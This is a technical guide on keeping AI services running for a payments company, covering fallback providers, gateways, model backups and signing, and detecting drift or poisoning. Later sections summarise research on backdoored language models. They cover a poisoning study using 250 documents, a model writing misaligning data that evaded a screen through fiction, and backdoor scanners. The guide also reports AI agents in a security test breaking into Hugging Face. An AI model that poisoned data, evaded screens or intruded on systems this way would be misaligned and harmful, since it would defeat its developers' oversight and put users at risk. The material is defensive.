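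| Second provider | First provider's outage or account block | Shared cloud, government order, rush of new traffic | Low when idle, more with reserved capacity | Second set of prompts, tests and contracts |
| Open-weight model, rented machines | Withdrawal of any commercial model | Cloud outage, shortage of machines | Hourly rent | Software updates and staff who can run it |
| Open-weight model, owned hardware | Nearly all outside failures | Local power cut, fire or broken parts | Highest initial cost | All of the above, plus repairs |
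| Rules or people | Any model failure | High volume, absent staff | Wages and slower service | Training and current reply templates |

An older model is the easiest substitute to set up, and it would have worked on 12 June. It would have been useless on 3 September, when Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 failed along with Anthropic's newer models. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Opus 4.8 among the last two models to recover. Services also drop older models. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would drop six models on 1 September, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team that had chosen one of those six as its fallback in the spring and forgotten about it would have had no fallback on 3 September.

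In case a model is withdrawn for a long time, Pivot Point Security recommends having at least one model that no outsider can revoke. It estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, which makes them good enough for most work. A business can use an open-weight model through a hosting firm's API or run it on machines it rents or buys. Using a hosting firm takes the least work, and the business can move the same weights to another host if the first one fails.

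Keeping an idle model running is expensive. If the support assistant's open-weight fallback needs two rented machines at $10 an hour each, running them all year costs

2 × 10 × 8,760 = 175,200 dollars

A five-hour outage of the assistant costs the company $15,000, so keeping a backup model running all the time pays for itself only if it prevents about 12 such outages a year. The company can instead store the backup's weights and setup files, and rent machines when an outage begins. If machines are available and startup takes an hour, the backup will be running well within the five-hour recovery time objective (RTO).

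The company could reasonably use the second provider for ordinary outages and the stored open-weight model when its usual model is withdrawn for a long time. Owning hardware would make more sense for a hospital or power company that has to keep working when its cloud provider is down.

### Putting a gateway in between

If the assistant's code names one provider's model in dozens of places, switching means rewriting and testing the code during an outage. A gateway program avoids this by receiving every request from the application and passing it to whichever model its settings specify. The application requests "support assistant", and the gateway adds the right model name, key, instructions and tool descriptions.

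The gateway has to handle different kinds of failure differently. When 10% of requests fail at random, retrying each failed request once reduces the failures customers see to about 1%, so switching would cause needless disruption. If more than 30% fail over five minutes, the gateway should switch. It should switch at once if the provider returns an error saying the model no longer exists, because retrying is pointless.

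The company also has to check which models its requests reach. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests reviewing model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still points to a suspended model. An alias such as "latest" may point to a different model every few months. Two routes can also lead to the same model, so one decision to suspend it can close both.

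That happened to customers of LLM Gateway, a company that sells access to many models. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* announced that the company had withdrawn the model from both its Anthropic and Amazon routes because of a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. Its system then returned a clear error to anyone who asked for the model by name and skipped it when choosing models automatically. The case also shows that a rented gateway is another supplier that can fail. The payments company could run its own gateway in two cloud regions and let the application show stored replies if neither region responds.

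### Testing the fallback before an outage

Instructions written for one model often work less well on another. For example, the usual model might answer 95% of the company's 400 test questions correctly, while the second provider's model answers 84% with the same instructions. A week of rewriting the instructions might raise the second model's score to 91%, just above the assistant's 90% minimum. But the 400 questions are only a sample of what customers ask, so the company would need a score of about 370 out of 400, or 92.5%, to be about 95% confident that the fallback would answer at least 90% of similar questions correctly.

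A fallback model's average test score can hide its most important failures. For example, the model may refuse to discuss how a card thief got into an account because the question resembles a request for help with fraud. The company should test such questions separately and have the gateway pass refusals to staff. It should also set some tests that the fallback must always pass, such as withholding a balance until the customer has proved who they are.

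Differences in format can do more damage than refusals. If one model writes an amount as 1250.00 and another writes 1.250,00, a program may read the second as 1.25 and refund the customer far too little. The gateway should check every structured answer against a fixed format and reject any that doesn't match.

Ticong suggests temporarily removing the usual model from a workflow and checking whether employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers. The company could also send 5% of ordinary questions to the fallback every day. At 600 questions an hour, that is 30 an hour, enough to reveal an expired key or a retired model before an outage.

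### Checking the data rules

An organization's data rules may forbid a fallback model that passes every test, and models from the same provider can have different data terms. GitHub told Copilot customers that Anthropic would keep Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days, while it kept none from the other Claude models in Copilot. Microsoft then removed Fable 5 from its own employees' Copilot because the retention broke its internal rules, according to InfoQ (2026).

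The support assistant handles names, account details and complaints about payments. Before sending these to a second provider, the company needs a data-processing contract and must know where the provider stores the data and for how long. It must also check what it has promised its own customers. Greenberg Traurig also lists validation procedures and industry rules. Lawyers are unlikely to finish this work within five hours on a Friday night, so the company should sign the contract when it chooses the fallback.

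If the second provider cannot accept personal data, the gateway can send it only general questions, such as how long a transfer takes, and leave the rest to staff. Software that masks names and card numbers would allow the gateway to send more questions, but it sometimes misses a name or number, so the company should test it on real conversations first.

### Reserving capacity

Suppose one provider handles 60 million tokens a minute and its rival handles 40 million, with a total capacity of 50 million. If the first provider fails and half its traffic moves to the rival, the rival receives 70 million tokens a minute and has to turn away two requests in seven. Just a sixth of the failed provider's traffic would bring the rival to capacity.

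There is little evidence that displaced customers have already overloaded a replacement model. Opus 4.8, the obvious replacement for Fable 5, began returning errors 73 minutes after the suspension notice on 12 June and recovered within about ten minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). But IsDown's incident list (2026) also shows errors on Opus 4.8 on three days in the two weeks before the suspension, so the 12 June errors may have been unrelated to displaced customers.

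The company's own account limits are a more predictable problem. If each of the 600 hourly questions uses 3,000 tokens, the assistant needs 30,000 tokens a minute. A little-used account at the second provider might allow only 10,000, enough for a third of the questions. Stored replies can answer 240 of the 600 questions, which lowers the need to 18,000 tokens a minute. The company should have the provider raise the limit to that level in advance and confirm it with a short test at full load.

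A crowded provider may reject requests even when they are within a customer's higher limit. Some providers sell guaranteed capacity. If 18,000 tokens a minute cost $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, the guarantee would have to prevent slightly more than one five-hour outage a year to be worth buying.

### Moving conversations that are already under way

Some customers will be halfway through a conversation when the usual model fails, so the gateway should keep its own copy of each conversation in a format that any model can read. It has to remove the first provider's encrypted reasoning, which no other provider can use, and discard any half-finished answer. For a long conversation, it can send the new model a short summary and the last few messages.

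Switching models requires more care when the assistant can take actions as well as write replies, because the fallback may repeat an action. Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund, the assistant issues it, and the model fails before confirming. The fallback receives what looks like an unanswered request and may issue the refund again. To prevent this, the company gives each refund a unique number, and the payment system does not process the same number twice. The gateway also sends the fallback a list of completed actions.

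### Switching back

Switching back to the usual model too early can cause a second interruption. On 7 July, Anthropic reported that success rates were back to normal 26 minutes after it began investigating errors. But problems continued, mainly with Fable 5, and it did not close the incident for another three hours and 18 minutes. OpenAI's outage on 23 July also resumed after the first recovery.

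The gateway could therefore send a tenth of new conversations to the usual model once the provider reports a fix. If fewer than 1% of requests to that model fail over 30 minutes, the gateway raises the share to half and later to all. Existing conversations finish on the fallback. If the usual model fails again the same day, the gateway stays on the fallback until an engineer changes it, so that it doesn't keep switching customers between the two. After a legal suspension, someone also has to confirm that the company may use the model again.

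A model may behave differently when it returns after a long absence. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found that the model refused basic biology questions. Before switching back, the company should rerun its 400 test questions and the daily cost estimate. It should stay on the fallback if the restored model no longer meets the 90% minimum.

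## Backing up a model so that it can be restored

A fallback keeps work going, but a company that loses a model it owns needs a backup to restore it. The weights are only one part of that backup.

### What to save together

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Engineers have to retrain the model, and the new one will behave somewhat differently |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens | A number may stand for a different word than it did in training, so the model produces nonsense |
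| Configuration, such as the number of layers and how the model tracks word order | The weights fail to load, or the model handles short documents and fails on long ones |
| Serving code and library versions | A newer library rejects the old file, or newer code sends amounts in cents to a model that learned from euros |
| Instructions and filters | The model answers in the wrong format or reveals things the filters used to block |
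| Retrieval index, which the model uses to search the company's documents | The support assistant answers without the help articles |
| Training data and its history | Nobody can find the records that poisoned the model, or retrain without them |
| Test sets and past scores | Nobody can tell whether the restored model works as well as before |

The company should store all of these under one version number, because parts from different months may not work together. A retrieval index, for example, holds embeddings from one model, and a search returns the wrong articles if a different embedding model processes the question. Engineers can rebuild a lost index from the articles, but at 20 passages a second, 50,000 passages take about 42 minutes of the assistant's five-hour RTO.

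The history of the training data should include where each record came from, when it arrived and who has changed it. Microsoft recommends checking each dataset's hash before use. If a model was trained on untracked data, Microsoft advises taking it out of service until someone can match it to a known dataset. For the fraud scorer, the history must also include label changes, because a payment marked honest in March may become a confirmed fraud in April.

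### How much space a model needs

Language models usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

That is enough to run the model but not to resume its training exactly where it stopped. Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights during training, keeps two running averages for every weight. One tracks recent corrections to the weight and the other tracks their squares. The training program also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, because many corrections are too small to register in 16 bits. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, add these up:

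| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Average of recent corrections | 4 |
| Average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 14 |

At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint takes up 980 GB, seven times as much as the weights alone.

Other published figures differ because they include different data. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses 16 bytes per parameter, but two of them hold the newest corrections, which the program can recalculate. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a system that saves only 12 bytes per parameter, because it rebuilds the 16-bit weights from the 32-bit copy. Its checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion parameters took up about 2 TB, almost exactly 12 bytes each. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 840 GB.

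The checkpoint also held the program's position in the training data, the state of its random number generator and a list of the data files. These took up less than 50 MB, so there is little reason to leave them out. Without the position, a resumed run could repeat or skip some data.

### When to keep the larger copy

The larger copy is essential during a long training run. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Their system frequently saves small updates in the memory of the training machine and a neighbouring one, and less frequently saves full copies in remote storage. A failed machine can recover from its neighbour's memory, but a power cut to the whole rack wipes both machines' memory, leaving only the remote copy.

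Storing one 980 GB copy of a model costs about $20 a month, at an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Saving a copy every hour during a 60-day training run would produce 1,440 copies, which would cost about $28,000 a month to store. The owner can instead keep only the last few hourly copies and one from each earlier week of the run.

Once training has finished, the full checkpoint is useful mainly for continuing the same run. Resuming without Adam's averages can cause large spikes in the model's error, according to *LLMTailor* (2026). Training a finished model for a new task usually starts with new averages, so the weights are enough. If the payments company's document reader has four billion parameters, its weights take up 8 GB and its full checkpoint takes up 56 GB. The company could delete the full checkpoint once the next version is in service.

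After a fire or a cloud outage, the replacement machines may have a different number of chips. The Olmo-core format is designed to allow for this, but its developers report no measurements of restoring a model onto a different arrangement of chips. An owner should test such a restore before relying on it.

### Keeping copies for long enough

If poisoned data entered training 45 days ago, a company that keeps only the last 30 daily versions of a model has no clean version left. If it also keeps one version a month for a year, its newest clean copy is between 45 and about 76 days old. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 30 daily copies of the weights take up 4.2 TB, and 12 monthly copies add 1.7 TB.

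The oldest copy must predate the longest plausible delay in detection. If that delay is *D* days and the company makes an archive copy every *g* days, the number of archive copies it needs is

*n* = *D* / *g* + 1

For a delay of 180 days and an archive every 30 days, *n* is 7. Six copies would not be enough, because just after a new copy replaces the oldest one, the oldest remaining copy is only 150 days old.

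The delay is hard to estimate. Customers usually report a fraud within weeks, but a backdoor that criminals seldom use could stay hidden for years. The company should therefore also keep, indefinitely, one version from each year and one from just before it adds each new data source. It can keep every version of the fraud scorer, because a year of nightly versions takes up only 1.8 GB.

An old fraud scorer is mainly useful for comparison, to help investigators find out when the scorer's behaviour changed. The company will probably have to retrain the scorer to reach its minimum quality again, so the backups of the training data have to go back at least as far as those of the models.

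### Protecting copies from alteration

An intruder with an administrator's password could delete every backup before attacking the model. In the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), security agencies from five countries recommend immutable storage, where files are locked so that they can't be changed or deleted. The company usually sets a date when the lock ends. Some services let a senior administrator lift the lock early, which an intruder using that account could also do, so the company should choose a lock that nobody can lift before the set date.

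It should also keep a copy offline, for example on an encrypted disk that staff disconnect and put in a safe. An intruder cannot reach the disk over the network, but somebody has to fetch it and keep it up to date. Monthly updates are enough for the document reader, whose RPO is 90 days. The fraud scorer's RPO is seven days, so its offline copy has to be updated weekly.

A hash can reveal a changed file, but an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. To guard against this, the company adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and an intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid one for an altered file.

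In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released free software for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) says the software works with models of any format and size, and recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uses the model.

A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately makes it easy to mix files from different versions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends listing the hashes of all the files in one manifest and signing that. The manifest should include the version number, because an intruder could otherwise replace this year's model with last year's, which also has a valid signature.

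A valid signature, like a matching hash, shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them, but not that the model was clean at the time. CoSAI warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

Signing a model helps with recovery when the signed record also lists the training data and test scores, as CoSAI suggests. Once investigators know which data was poisoned, they can look up which versions were trained on it, which makes it easier to choose a version to restore.

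### Every copy is another thing to steal

The company made theft harder when it deleted seven stray copies of the document reader's weights, but a backup programme adds copies again. The NSA guidance contains the same tension, because it recommends immutable backups and then advises irretrievably deleting models and keys once a process that exposes them has finished. The company can do both by deleting working copies after each training run and keeping the archive only in locked storage in a separate cloud account and in the safe.

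It should encrypt the archive and split the key among several people. One method treats the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is

*y* = 7 + 3*x*

Three managers each get one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one manager cannot work out the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

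Giving out three shares also makes it more likely that enough managers can be reached on a Saturday night to rebuild the key. If each manager is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, two particular managers are both reachable 81% of the time, but at least two of the three are reachable 97% of the time. That is still not reliable enough for the fraud scorer's 90-minute RTO, so the company keeps the most recent nightly versions under the ordinary key service and uses the split key only for the archive.

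Alarms on reads work particularly well for an archive, because almost nobody has a reason to open it outside a scheduled drill.

### When the law requires deletion

Customers in the EU can ask a company to delete their personal data. The company normally has to respond within a month, though it may have grounds to refuse, for instance if another law requires it to keep payment records. If a record is in storage that is locked for a year, the company cannot erase it until the lock expires.

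One solution is to encrypt each customer's training records with a separate key before putting them in locked storage. To delete the records, the company destroys the key. The keys must stay in ordinary storage, and their backups must expire quickly, or the company could still recover a key it claims to have destroyed. The company should ask its lawyers whether the regulator accepts this as deletion.

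Deleting records also makes the training data incomplete, so engineers can no longer reproduce an old model exactly, which is a good reason to keep the weights as well as the data. But old weights may still contain deleted personal data, so the company should keep a list of the deleted records' numbers and check it before restoring an old version. If the old model was trained on a deleted identity document, the company may have to retrain it first.

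### When the original is on someone else's hub

Many companies download open-weight models from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Some keep no copy and download the model again whenever they need it. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into the platform, and its users had to ask whether the models they had downloaded were still the ones the developers had published.

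Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to review recent account activity. A later report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the recorded activity to 9–13 July. The intruders accessed the content of five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, but no other hosted models, datasets or packages were affected.

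Users therefore seem not to have been harmed, but for at least a week they could not have known that. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could check the file themselves, while other users had to rely on the platform's investigation. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide describes a command that compares downloaded files with the hub's checksums. This command detects damaged downloads, but it would miss tampering by an intruder who changed both the file and its checksum on the hub. A signature made with the developer's own key would still reveal the change.

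The payments company keeps its own copy of the open-weight model that serves as the support assistant's last fallback. It should record the exact version and hash when it downloads the model, and check the developer's signature if there is one. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025.

### Restoring the model and checking its scores

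Engineers should start with a clean machine and a public key obtained from outside the backup, since an intruder could have replaced a key stored inside it. They use the key to check the backup's signature, then install the recorded library versions and load the model. Before looking at any of the model's answers, they confirm that the tokenizer turns a few sample texts into the same numbers as before.

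Next, they compare the model's answers with the recorded ones, as in a restore drill. This is simple for the fraud scorer, because each of 10,000 recorded payments should get the same score as before to several decimal places.

Language models are harder to check because identical weights can give different answers on different machines. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 setups that varied the type of chip, the number of chips and how many questions the machine processed together. They turned off deliberate randomness, so any differences came from rounding. Across the setups, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems, but only one point on a set of 500 problems. Calculating in 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation.

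A restore test should therefore use a large set of questions and, if possible, the original type and number of chips. Yuan and colleagues recommend either one run in 32-bit arithmetic or several runs with random sampling, with the average and margin of error reported for the latter. Engineers can also compare the probabilities the model gives each token, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) does to study these differences. If they feed the original model's recorded answer to the restored model and compare the probabilities token by token, a word that the restored model would have chosen differently does not affect the rest of the comparison.

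Suppose the original document reader gets 1,956 of 2,000 test fields right, or 97.8%, and the restored one gets 1,948, or 97.4%. Both are above the 97% minimum. The restored reader gets 14 fields wrong that the original got right, and six right that the original got wrong. If rounding were as likely to correct an answer as to make it wrong, at least 14 of the 20 changes would be for the worse about 6% of the time, so the lower score could be due to chance.

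The 20 changed fields still need an explanation. If the original model scored its top two answers almost equally for all of them, rounding is the likely cause. If 12 of them are dates from the same country, the restored system is probably using the wrong date settings, and the engineers should fix those before customers use the system.

To test a checkpoint meant for further training, the engineers also resume training for a few hundred steps and compare the error at each step with the original log. If the error jumps at the start, the Adam optimizer's averages are probably missing or damaged.

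## Finding out that a model has been poisoned or has got worse

Engineers restore a backup only after somebody notices that the model in service has gone wrong. That can take months if the model has been poisoned or if a software fault has made its answers only slightly worse.

### How poison gets in

| Route | What the attacker does | Most exposed model at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Edits pages that developers collect for training | The downloaded open-weight fallback |
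| User feedback | Rates bad answers as good, or lets fraud pass as honest | Fraud scorer |
| Bought datasets | Sells or publishes data with planted examples | Document reader |
| Fine-tuning files | Gets hired by a contractor that writes training examples | Document reader |
| Altered weights | Replaces a model file, or publishes a tampered model | The downloaded fallback |
| Retrieval documents | Plants text that the model looks up when answering | Support assistant |

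Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The fraud scorer is vulnerable to poisoning because it treats a payment as legitimate unless somebody reports it. A criminal can make hundreds of small payments between his own accounts, never report them, and so train the scorer to give lower fraud scores to other payments that share some detail with them.

Poisoned retrieval documents don't change the model's weights. If someone adds a false refund policy to the help articles, the assistant will repeat it whichever model it runs on. Agents that keep notes between conversations have a similar weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that use a document to plant instructions in an agent's stored memory.

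### The 250-document study

In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

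Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

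Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and a more complicated backdoor might need more documents. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The fraud scorer is a different kind of model, so the figure of 250 is a poor guide to how much poisoned data it would take to corrupt it. But the company should not count on clean data to dilute the effect of poisoned data.

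### Screening the training data

Developers often have another model read the training data and flag anything harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude was told to write data that would pass the screen but make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Claude could practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. An outsider who cannot practise would find this harder, so companies should keep the details of their screens private. Companies also should not accept a seller's clean screening report as proof that a dataset is safe.

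Another approach is to train a small model on each new batch and see how it behaves. This can also fail, because poisoned examples that have little effect alone can plant a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). The paper suggests that when every example contains the trigger, the model tends to link the odd behaviour to the task as a whole, and that adding clean examples lets it learn to link the behaviour to the trigger. The company should therefore test each new batch both alone and mixed with the data it will join.

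### What a test score can show

Suppose the support assistant answered 90% of 500 test questions correctly last month and 85% of another 500 this month. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 500) ≈ 0.021

The fall of five percentage points is about 2.4 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a fall that large would happen by chance about once in 120 comparisons. In a single test, that is good evidence of a real change, but a company that ran the comparison every night would get about three false alarms a year.

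The test is sharper if the company uses the same 500 questions both times and counts only the changed answers, as with the restored document reader. If 40 answers got worse and 15 got better, the score still falls by five points, but chance would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 2,000 comparisons. Small declines need much larger tests. To detect a fall from 90% to 89% as clearly as the fall in the first example, the company would need about 10,800 separate questions each month.

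No realistic test of this kind is likely to find a well-hidden backdoor. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, there is a 0.5% chance that 500 ordinary questions include it, and one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.2 percentage points. The company would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and somebody would still have to recognise the bad answer. An attacker can also choose a phrase that no customer uses as the trigger.

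### Routine checks

The easiest check is to compare the hashes of the live weights, code and datasets with the recorded hashes. This detects swapped files, but not poisoning that happened before the hashes were recorded.

Every night, the company should also compare the new fraud scorer with the previous one on the same set of past payments. A slow attack could reduce the scorer's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point each night, which is too little to notice but adds up to three points in a month. The company should therefore also compare the new version with those from one and three months earlier.

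Confirmed fraud is the best measure of how well the scorer works, but customers can take weeks to report it. Suppose they report 30% of frauds within a week and 90% within eight weeks. This week's total will then always look low beside that of a week last month. The company can make a fair comparison after one week if it counts only the frauds reported within seven days of payment for every week it compares. It also needs to phone a random sample of customers whose payments the scorer blocked, because it has no other reliable way to learn which of those payments were legitimate.

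Fraud reports can expose a backdoor that test scores miss, since a criminal has to use the backdoor to profit from it. If 45 of last month's 60 missed frauds carried the same rare payment reference, somebody should investigate that reference even if the model's average performance is excellent.

To measure drift, the company can compare the mix of payments with an earlier period. One common measure, the population stability index, is

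PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the current share of payments in group *i* and *qᵢ* the earlier share. Suppose small, medium and large payments used to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, and now make up 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a minor change and one above 0.25 a major one. The index misses frauds that look just like last year's honest payments, because the mix stays the same.

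Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. If the assistant normally gets 20 complaints a day, the daily count will usually vary between 11 and 29 by chance, so 35 is worth investigating. Each complaint should include the model version, server and region, so that staff can see whether complaints cluster around any of them.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

A scanner searches for a backdoor before anyone uses it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced one that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works:

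1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts. A piece is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes less varied, and if the output differs sharply from the usual one.

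The scanner does not have to find the whole trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 20%. For backdoors that made the model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models.

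The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it casts doubt on the assumption that models leak these examples more than it measures how well the scanner works.

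Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token and compared this with the same measurement for clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But an attacker who knew the method could hide this sign during training without weakening the backdoor.

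Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small coding model's weights, and a description of what the fine-tuning was for. The backdoor made the coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model found most of these backdoors when fine-tuning had changed the whole model, but none of the 48 in adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour. The reviewing model did better with a simpler check, which ran the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. That check caught 46 of 47 backdoored models and 41 of 48 adapters. Bulut did not test either method against an attacker trying to evade it.

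| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Bulut, weight summary | The weights, the original model, clean fine-tuned versions and a description of the intended change | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

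The rates are not directly comparable, because each study planted its own backdoors in different models.

A customer who rents a model cannot use these methods, because they need access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, 200 of them would have a 99% chance of finding a trigger, but also a 29% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a clean model. The detection rate varied widely between models, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

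The payments company can scan the open-weight model it downloaded as a fallback. Microsoft has not tested its scanner on models that handle images, so the document reader needs other checks. These scanners do not apply to the fraud scorer, so the company has to rely on its records of training data and on confirmed cases of fraud.

### Two periods when Claude got worse

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when users complained about Claude's answers. The problems came from Anthropic's own faults and decisions, not from attacks. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. Claude Code is the company's programming tool.

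| Began | What changed | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September, later on some cloud platforms |
| 25 August 2025 | A wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | 2 September |
| 25–26 August 2025 | New code exposed a compiler bug that could make the model skip its most probable token | 4–12 September, depending on the model |
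| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | An instruction to keep answers short made Claude worse at coding | 20 April |

Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. A routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Even if accuracy on those requests had dropped from 90% to 50%, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.3 points, far too little to detect with a 500-question test. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but staff did not immediately connect them with the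 change.

Anthropic's tests also missed the faults because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The reasoning bug of March 2026 got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic discovered the harm when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

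### Telling the causes apart

In the earlier example, fraud losses double on a Friday evening while every server looks healthy. The company can test the possible causes, starting with those it can rule out fastest.

1. **List recent changes.** Staff write down every new model version, setting, software release and data source since shortly before the trouble began. They compare the dates with the losses and complaints, broken down by server and region.
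2. **Replay recorded payments.** Engineers send old payments through the live service and through the same model version on a clean machine. If only the live scores differ from the recorded ones, the cause is a serving fault. They should use a new connection for each request and cover every group of servers. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, 500 requests have a 98% chance of hitting it at least once.
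3. **Compare versions.** If the clean machine gives the same scores as the live service, the engineers run the current scorer and one from before the trouble on both old and recent payments.

| Old payments | Recent payments | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions do well | Both do badly | Customers or criminals have changed their behaviour |
| The current version does worse | The current version does worse | Training went wrong, through poison, wrong labels or a bug |
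| Both do well | Only the current version misses one narrow group of frauds | Possibly a backdoor |

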